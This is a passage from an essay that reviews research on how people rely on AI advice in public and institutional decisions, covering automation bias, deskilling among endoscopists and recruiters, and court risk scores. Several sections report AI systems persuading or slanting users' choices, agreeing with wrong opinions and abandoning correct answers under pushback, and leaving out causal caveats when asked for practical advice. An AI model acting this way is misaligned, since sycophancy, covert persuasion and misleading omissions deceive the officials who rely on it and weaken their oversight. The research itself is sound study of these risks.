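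A good record also makes over-reliance more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The model of the busy minister would predict this, since checking a reliable adviser is seldom worth the effort. An institution therefore cannot count on a better system to reduce over-reliance, although there will be fewer wrong recommendations to follow.

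Under-reliance seems more likely when people can see the advice fail or have already formed their own view. Participants who were told each defendant's outcome abandoned the score soon after learning the first outcome. In the aircraft experiment, where everyone had to answer before seeing the recommendation, both groups kept their first answers most of the time. The civilians did so even though their practice results gave them little reason for confidence.

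Accountability has the opposite effect to time pressure. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, people show less automation bias when they are accountable to others for their decisions, which could matter for elected or highly visible officials. A councillor who has to defend a budget line at a public meeting has a reason to check the forecast behind it. The effect might be much smaller for a caseworker whose decisions nobody reads unless someone appeals.

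The same person can rely too much on one piece of advice and too little on another. A minister might accept an AI's cost forecasts, which she cannot check, and dismiss its sound advice about her home region because she thinks she knows the region. Telling her to trust the AI less would make her more careful with the forecasts, but also more likely to dismiss the sound advice.

### What a twelve-minute task leaves out

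The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the first pretrial experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents. Over the whole task, a participant who copied the score every time would have earned only about four cents more than the average person who saw it. The typical participant finished in 12 minutes, as did the typical cadet, whose reward was 0.1 per cent of the marks for a course. Many of them could reasonably have chosen not to try very hard.

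Higher stakes would not necessarily lead to better checking. A judge may read a file more carefully because someone's liberty depends on it, but she may also follow a high score because she fears releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Green and Chen accept that laypeople in a laboratory do not reflect how experts make real decisions, but they point out that judges share many of the public's biases and that financial professionals are more prone than laypeople to some of them. The use of laypeople is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to dismiss the results.

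An official can usually do things that the participants could not, such as consult colleagues, read a file or postpone the decision. She may also have a quota, a supervisor who dislikes delays and a form on which she must give reasons only when she disagrees with the AI. A laboratory could vary these conditions one at a time, but in an office they occur together and may affect one another. It is therefore hard to predict from a short experiment whether an official will check the AI's advice more or less than a student would.

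Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, so a student saw several failures in about an hour of flying. If an AI adviser to a cabinet made a serious mistake once in 500 recommendations, ministers could go a year without seeing one. Researchers would need a very large or very long experiment to measure how ministers respond to mistakes that rare.

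The pretrial experiments could only use defendants whom a court had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done. Every case came with a ready-made profile and a fixed question. Participants could not ask for a social worker's report or suggest texting the defendant a reminder of his court date, which might have lowered the risk they were trying to predict.

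## Experiments with fluent advice from language models

A councillor who doubts a chatbot's forecast for home care can ask for its reasons, object to them and get a polite, well-written reply within seconds, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score can only use it or ignore it. The exchange might help the councillor check the forecast, since it is easier to find fault with reasons than with a bare number. But several paragraphs of sensible prose might also discourage her from checking, because they give the impression that somebody has already done so.

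### Adopting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole. For example, a treasurer who uses software to add up the departments' bids is offloading, but she surrenders if she asks it which bids are reasonable and takes the reply as her own opinion.

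The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It added a short explanation either way, so a wrong answer looked much like a right one.

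| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 80 per cent rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong advice was the answer people tend to think of first, and those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many followers would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, is a better measure of the harm. It is an average over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat made no difference, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did open it, and right advice raised it by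 about 46.

Participants rejected 20 per cent of the wrong advice they received and 7 per cent of the right advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Those rates would serve them badly with a more reliable adviser. If the chatbot were wrong in only one case in 20 and people rejected its advice at the same rates, about seven of every eight pieces of advice they rejected would be right.

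The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A councillor who checks a forecast only when she feels unsure may therefore miss the bad ones.

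A time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people worse at solving the puzzles alone. It did not significantly change how well they told right advice from wrong, but in that experiment they did not do this very well even without a limit, when they followed 80 per cent of the right advice and 75 per cent of the wrong advice.

Combining money with feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. They had become better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, not just more suspicious of it, but they still followed most of the wrong advice. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which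 of the two helped.

Feedback had the opposite effect in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, where participants who learned what each defendant had done soon stopped following the risk score. The tasks may explain the difference. When someone follows advice and gets a puzzle wrong, the advice was bad, but a single arrest is little evidence that a risk score was wrong. Most cabinet decisions are like the pretrial task in this respect, and ministers can't find out within seconds whether they chose correctly.

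Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify as cognitive surrender 73 per cent of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it gave them a wrong answer. They inferred this from people's answers and did not observe how much anyone had thought. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would also count as surrendering. The true rate of unthinking acceptance is therefore probably lower, though the damage to accuracy is the same.

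### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A council that does not know what home care will cost can postpone the vote or pay for a survey, but only if it notices that it does not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to notice their own ignorance.

Researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used was almost always wrong.

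In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. In the only experiment that measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent among participants with no money at stake, but raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues also gave some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining to answer. When a reminder of these stakes appeared before every question, people with AI declined 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. People without AI declined 41 per cent of the time under the same stakes.

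The participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, so following it could have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it cannot have been. Someone who has forgotten the film, and has found chatbots reliable on such things before, has a decent reason to accept the answer. Even a confidence of 76 is defensible for a person who believes that the chatbot is right three times out of four. The minister who overestimated how good her adviser's recommendations were when she chose a hospital site was also being rational, but it did her no good.

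In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. People declined to answer 1 per cent of the time when they saw it and 35 per cent when they did not. This setup is closer than a chat window to how an official adviser works, because a system that attaches a recommendation to every cabinet paper gives ministers an answer before they can realise they don't have one.

### Advisers told to persuade

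In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. By June there was evidence that it could be more effective than the work of experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

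The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and could win £1,000.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

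These systems had instructions to persuade people, which an adviser to a cabinet should not have. The results therefore show what an adviser could do if the people who configure it wanted a particular decision, but they do not measure the influence of an honest adviser. Ministers may also hold firmer views than the participants did, although firm views can change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

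Language models may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could make participants less sure of their political attitudes, but not more sure. If this applies to ministers, an AI told to persuade them would be better at raising doubts about a colleague's plan than at building enthusiasm for another.

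Most of the effect found by Hackenburg and colleagues wore off. When they contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting political beliefs but much less so about institutions, because a council that votes the same evening it reads the advice would vote while the effect was strongest.

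### How much of the influence is fluency

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of good writing. AI systems differ from human debaters in speed, knowledge and length of response as well as polish, and Shaw and Nave's participants saw only fluent advice.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to separating these features. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it.

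The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of these claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. A confident tone does not seem to explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less.

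The number of claims probably matters more than how emphatically the persuader makes them. But the evidence for this is partly a correlation between a few group averages. The researchers also could not tell whether each extra claim persuades a little or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. This matters for a council because a longer briefing may deserve its influence if each claim adds real information, but padding would work just as well if length alone impresses people.

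Readers were poor at noticing false claims. Whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An earlier study in *Science* had nearly 77,000 British participants, according to The Spokesman-Review. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the most persuasive chatbots in that study shared many facts, but that the ones that gave the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

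Other researchers have added expressions of uncertainty, explanations or sources to incorrect AI answers, in experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). *VArify* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

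Adding "I'm not sure" or a source to an answer changes more than its style, because the first is information about the answer and the second gives the reader something to check. To test the effect of fluency alone, researchers could give two groups of officials the same wrong forecast, with the same facts and stated confidence, in polished prose for one group and clumsy prose for the other. Few experiments come close to this, so the common worry that people defer to AI because it writes well is plausible but largely untested.

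### Advisers with a slant

An adviser can push a decision in one direction even if nobody told it to persuade. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants proposed a budget, received feedback from a chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final version. They did not know that the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to take a liberal or a conservative position.

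Participants moved money in the direction of the chatbot's bias, even when the bias went against their own party's priorities. The table shows the average change in each department's share, in percentage points.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats advised by the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans advised by the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

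In a €40 million council budget, 5.7 percentage points would be almost €2.3 million. The mayors were free to ignore the advice, and nearly half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion.

The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative one talked about protecting citizens and supporting veterans who had made sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. This is influence over the agenda, since the chatbots changed what the mayors thought the budget was for, possibly without saying anything false.

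About 54 per cent of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. This suggests that a warning label may not be enough. But the groups were small, and the people who noticed the bias may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit of noticing. The study also used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and measured only immediate effects.

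*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could influence people through framing, without open partisanship or false information. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The value-framed chatbots significantly changed people's choices. As with the mayors, the decision was about a budget, and nobody could look up the right answer.

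An assistant that suggests words while someone writes could influence the writer less noticeably. For example, an official explaining why she rejected a grant might accept a suggested ending to her sentence that gives a reason she had not considered. Fisher and colleagues describe the evidence on such tools, including a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, as mixed, because some experiments found an influence and others did not. Any such influence would be a particular problem for the written reasons that courts and appeal bodies rely on.

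Users can also slant a model's advice through sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which stating a wrong opinion led models from seven families to agree with it 64 per cent of the time on average. In another, by Fanous and colleagues, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

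This makes it risky to test an AI adviser by arguing with it. A minister who objects to a sound forecast may get an apology and a revised figure. The record would then show advice that matches her decision, so an auditor counting overrides would miss that she had rejected the original forecast. The same review cites Rathje and colleagues, who found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

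### Summaries of the past

An AI adviser that retrieves and summarises past decisions can be accurate and still favour one side. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the facts accurate.

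The hypothetical council that cut road repairs and later reversed the cut could run into the same problem. One summary of the minutes might say that the council restored the money after a hard winter damaged the roads, and another that it did so after haulage firms complained. Both could be true, but the first makes the repairs look necessary, while the second makes them look like a favour to a lobby.

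Summaries of individual cases carry a similar risk, with more direct consequences. If summaries of care files mention that a man cannot climb stairs but omit the same difficulty for a woman, a conscientious caseworker could treat them differently without being prejudiced. Reading summaries one at a time would rarely reveal this difference, because each could be reasonable on its own. Institutions can test for it fairly easily by having the system summarise the same file twice, changing only the person's gender.

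### Recommendations from weak evidence

Policy advice usually depends on a claim about cause and effect. Suppose districts with more home-care visits have fewer hospital admissions. The visits may keep people healthy, or those districts may be richer. Paying for more visits would reduce admissions only in the first case.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether language models point out this kind of problem. The experiment used six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each with a correlation that did not justify a causal claim. Okumura gave each scenario to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, sometimes asking for academic scrutiny and sometimes for practical advice. To count as cautious, a response had to acknowledge that the evidence was insufficient, name what prevented a causal conclusion, and propose further checks.

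The models responded cautiously to 92–100 per cent of the academic questions but only 7–18 per cent of the practical ones. When the prompt asked for concrete recommendations or for reasons to support a decision, one response in 200 was cautious.

The models could evidently recognise the problem, because asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71 to 100 per cent of cases. But that request identifies what the model left out, and a councillor who knew to make it would already be close to spotting the flaw.

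A researcher who asks what the home-care figures show would therefore probably hear about the richer districts, while a councillor who asks what to do about hospital admissions would get a plan for more visits. The councillor, who has the power to spend the money, is thus less likely to hear the warning. Marcoccia and colleagues found a tendency that makes this worse: people who have a ready answer seldom decide that they don't know enough.

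Okumura's scenarios all concerned one subject, and a language model judged the responses. Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment does not show how many bad decisions it would lead to. An experienced official might supply the missing caution herself, as she would with an enthusiastic human consultant.

### Where the advice helped

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when the chatbot was wrong. At those rates, people would do better with the chatbot than without it if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Most systems that an institution would consider buying should be right more often than that.

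The threshold is low because the puzzles are hard. An official who already decides 90 per cent of her cases correctly could gain at most 10 percentage points from correct advice. If wrong advice still lowered her accuracy by 14 points, the adviser would have to be right in about 59 per cent of cases to avoid reducing her accuracy overall.

Good advice especially helped people who were short of time. With 30 seconds per puzzle, participants got 33 per cent right without the chatbot. Those who used it regularly got 71 per cent right when its answers were correct and 12 per cent when they were wrong. An overworked minister has the most to gain from a good adviser but can also be badly misled by a poor one.

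Not everyone in the same experiment relied on the chatbot. About a third of participants opened it once or never, and their accuracy was nearly the same whether it was set to be right or wrong. Conversations with AI can also leave people better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such conversations increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, and other work in which they durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

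The evidence for both these benefits and the harms comes mostly from members of the public working on puzzles, trivia and opinion questions. Professionals deciding cases in their own field could do better, because they have more knowledge to check the advice against. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations gain when the human is better at the task than the AI. But it isn't certain, because the knowledge-graph experts trusted wrong answers that came with attractive diagrams. A convincing trial would give caseworkers real files and a mixture of right and wrong advice, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who had only the files.

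## What repeated use does to vigilance and skill

An adviser can gain influence without being persuasive. If plain recommendations arrive every morning and are nearly always right, the people who receive them may stop checking them and eventually lose the ability to check them well. An hour-long experiment can detect the loss of vigilance, but the loss of skill takes longer to appear.

### How checking wears away

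Suppose a benefits officer needs five minutes to check an AI system's recommendation and spots nine out of ten errors in the files she checks. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she finds an error every 56 minutes on average. If the system improves so that only one in 100 is wrong, each error takes her more than nine hours to find. Checking is now a poor use of her day, so she does less of it even though she is no lazier than before, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

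When she checks less, she also gets less practice. She used to weigh the medical evidence in every claim and now does so in only a few a week. If this lowers the share of errors she spots from nine in ten to six in ten, each error will take her almost 14 hours to find, which gives her even less reason to look.

As her skill declines, she misses more of the system's errors. She takes each missed error for a correct recommendation, so the system seems to get more reliable even when it doesn't.

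The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated what they could and left a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch closely for rare events for more than about half an hour, and that skills fade without use, yet taking over from a failing machine requires more skill than running it normally. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant relied on skills they had learned by running it by hand, which their successors would never learn. Similarly, a caseworker who decided claims for 20 years before the AI arrived may remain good at checking its recommendations for some time, but a new colleague who has never decided claims without them may never learn to check them well.

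Attention can lapse much faster than skill. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. An advisory system avoids late alarms because it waits for approval, but a person can approve its advice with very little attention.

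### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check advice less when it is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent or almost always, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and he scored the recruiters on the other 32.

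The table leaves out the near-perfect AI. The figures for the two AI groups are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

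Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 60 per cent longer on each application than those with the better one, which is good evidence that people relax when advice is more accurate. The evidence is weak for the experiment's better-known claim, that the better AI led to worse decisions. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance. The gap is larger on the scale that gives more credit for confident right answers, but its statistical significance is only borderline.

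Inattention also does not fully explain the recruiters' results. Those who had the better AI were right in 74 per cent of cases, but would have been right in about 85 per cent if they had copied it every time, so they must have rejected a good deal of sound advice. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have done best to let that AI decide.

The worse AI raised the accuracy of very experienced recruiters by about three percentage points and barely helped the rest. With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others (11 points against 17), because they kept trusting their own judgment when they should have followed the advice. These comparisons are uncertain because the groups were small. But if experience makes people better at checking a flawed adviser, an institution has reason to worry about any arrangement that stops its staff from gaining it.

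The experiment took about an hour, so it shows how people respond to an adviser's known quality more than it shows the effects of months of use. Accuracy did not fall between the first and second halves of the scored applications, but the extra time recruiters spent on each application when they had the worse AI fell from about 12 seconds to eight. They may have been becoming less alert or just getting quicker at the task.

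### Seconds per recommendation

Lack of time does not explain how little the recruiters checked. They were paid for an hour to review 44 applications, which allowed 82 seconds for each, and recruiters without AI used about 20 seconds. Many officials, however, are short of time.

Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day to check an AI system's recommendations, 2 per cent of which are wrong. A proper check takes ten minutes, so she can do 42 a day. She picks those 42 at random, finds every error in them and approves the rest unread.

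| Recommendations per day | Time available for each | Share she can check | Errors she finds per day | Errors she approves per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8 min 24 s | 84% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 2 min 6 s | 21% | 0.84 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 25 s | 4% | 0.84 | 19.16 |

She can't tell from her own work that anything is getting worse, because she finds just under one error a day however many recommendations arrive. Meanwhile, the number of errors she approves rises 120-fold. Her manager could see the problem by dividing her hours by her caseload, but an institution that bought the AI to get through more cases may not want to do that calculation. She could catch more errors by checking risky files instead of random ones, if she could tell which files were risky.

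Some approvals would not be a real check even with a small caseload. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several AI systems that write software still prompt a person to approve commands whose consequences that person cannot realistically assess in the time available. A minister with one free hour and 20 recommendations has three minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to question a cost forecast.

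### Sixteen rounds with the same bad adviser

Johannes Walter, an economist, wrote in The Parliament Magazine that a new experiment showed people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm works. His claim is broader than the experiment supports.

In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) showed participants images of about 900 to 3,100 dots. Participants had a minute to estimate the number, which was too little time to count. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. They did this 16 times and earned more for better estimates. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result, but most of the dots were in the middle, so its estimates were far too low.

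The researchers divided 1,263 participants into four groups. One group read how the algorithm worked, another learned the true number after each round, a third got both, and the fourth got neither. The table gives the average factor by which final estimates differed from the advice and from the true number. A factor of 2 means an estimate was double or half the number it was compared with.

| Help given | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth |
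| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| True number after each round | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.2 |

People with no help moved towards the bad advice, on average, in all 16 rounds. In the second round, even the estimates they made before seeing new advice clustered around the number the algorithm had given in the first. This is a problem for any institution that asks officials for their own view before showing them the AI's, because after months of advice that view may no longer be independent.

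The explanation taught people to discount the advice, which Walter's sentence omits, but it did not improve their estimates. They seem to have realised that the algorithm was wrong without having a better answer. Walter makes this point himself in his 2023 policy brief, *Human Oversight Done Right*, where he treats spotting a bad recommendation and correcting it as separate skills. The table probably exaggerates the harm from the explanation, because some participants who read the explanation entered absurd numbers such as zero. Biermann and colleagues conclude only that the explanation did not help.

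It was also reasonable to give the algorithm some weight. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the average first estimate among people with no help was further from the truth than the algorithm's. The algorithm was a poor adviser, but participants were poor judges of it and got no feedback on its accuracy or their own. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. The later version is more cautious about how far this applies beyond the dots task.

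Learning the true number helped considerably, perhaps because it let people ignore the algorithm rather than because it revealed the algorithm's errors. Someone who knows that the last image had 2,000 dots can judge whether the next has more or fewer.

A further 302 participants got both kinds of help and saw two kinds of image in turn. The algorithm was accurate on one kind, where the dots were spread evenly. Participants followed it more closely on those images, and seeing it do well there did not make them trust it more on the others. People can therefore learn where an adviser is weak, at least when they find out the truth quickly and can recognise the situations where it fails. A cabinet choosing between a rail link and a set of clinics would usually lack both advantages, though a caseworker might have them with some types of claim.

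### Endoscopists after months with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can point out suspected growths during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

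*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports the results of a study that used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. That is equivalent to doctors finding an adenoma in 60 fewer patients for every 1,000 examined without AI.

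The dispute is over whether AI caused the fall. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", since it appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. The review lists other possible causes, including a different mix of patients, the season and trends already under way.

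Detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers. This finding could count against their case, because a centre whose rate is high partly by luck will tend to fall back towards the average in the next period whether or not it uses AI.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months seems a short time to forget something one has done 2,000 times. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and searched less actively when it was off. The detection rates are consistent with either explanation, but a reminder might reverse a lapse of vigilance, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

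A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
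| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors detected more while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse after having AI than before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Those doctors also had not measurably benefited from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any one of them.

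AI might even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study had only six endoscopists, so the difference could reflect the individuals rather than the training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies to every kind of AI assistance. A system that points at a growth gives a trainee an example to learn from, unlike one that only recommends "refuse".

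### From the clinic to the cabinet

The colonoscopy results apply best to officials who search many similar files for a few problems, such as tax inspectors or auditors. Like endoscopists, they could get used to looking only where the system points, and would then make omission errors when it missed something. Their managers might be slower to notice, because few offices measure detection as carefully as these clinics do.

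Losing unaided skill could also do more harm in an office than in a clinic. A clinic can leave the AI on, so weaker unaided detection matters mainly when the system is unavailable or misses a growth. But an official whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes needs to be able to judge a case without it.

The results are much weaker evidence about ministers and company directors, who make fewer decisions and make them by argument. A finance minister's staff are more likely to lose skill than she is, since three months with an AI adviser will hardly erase her political judgment. If the ministry's economists stop building their own forecasts, she may find in five years that nobody in the ministry can produce an alternative to the system's. Even if she knew the system's forecast was wrong, she would then have nothing to replace it with, like the participants who knew that the dot estimates were wrong.

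There is little long-term evidence on officials. In some court records covering several years, judges followed risk scores less over time, so deference does not always grow with use. But those records contain decisions made with the scores, so they do not show whether the judges became worse at assessing defendants without them. No published study appears to have measured the unaided judgment of caseworkers, ministers or board members before, during and after a period with an AI adviser.

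An agency could run such a study at modest cost. Before introducing the system, it would ask its staff to decide a sample of past cases whose outcomes it knew. Every year afterwards, it would give them a similar sample to decide without the AI and compare the results with earlier ones, ideally also with those of an office that had not yet adopted the system. The agency would have to plan this before the launch, because it could not measure its staff's original skill once they had worked with the system for a year.

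## What court and agency records show

Many judges and caseworkers routinely receive algorithmic advice on decisions that affect someone's liberty or income, and they have full power to reject it. Their files record the advice and the decision, but rarely what the official would have decided without the advice. Researchers have therefore looked for situations that allow this comparison, such as a score cutoff, a policy change or the random assignment of cases to judges.

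### Sentencing in Virginia

In the 1990s Virginia lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a score to help choose them. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet on each eligible person convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence, with points for age, criminal record, employment and so on. If the total fell below a cutoff, the cover sheet carried a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or, for someone facing prison, perhaps a shorter jail term, and the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

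*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores, but detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. These details come from their 2019 working paper of the same title.

Judges diverted only 44 per cent of the defendants for whom the score recommended it. Stevenson and Doleac measured the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had similar ages, records and offences but were not recommended for diversion. Those just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

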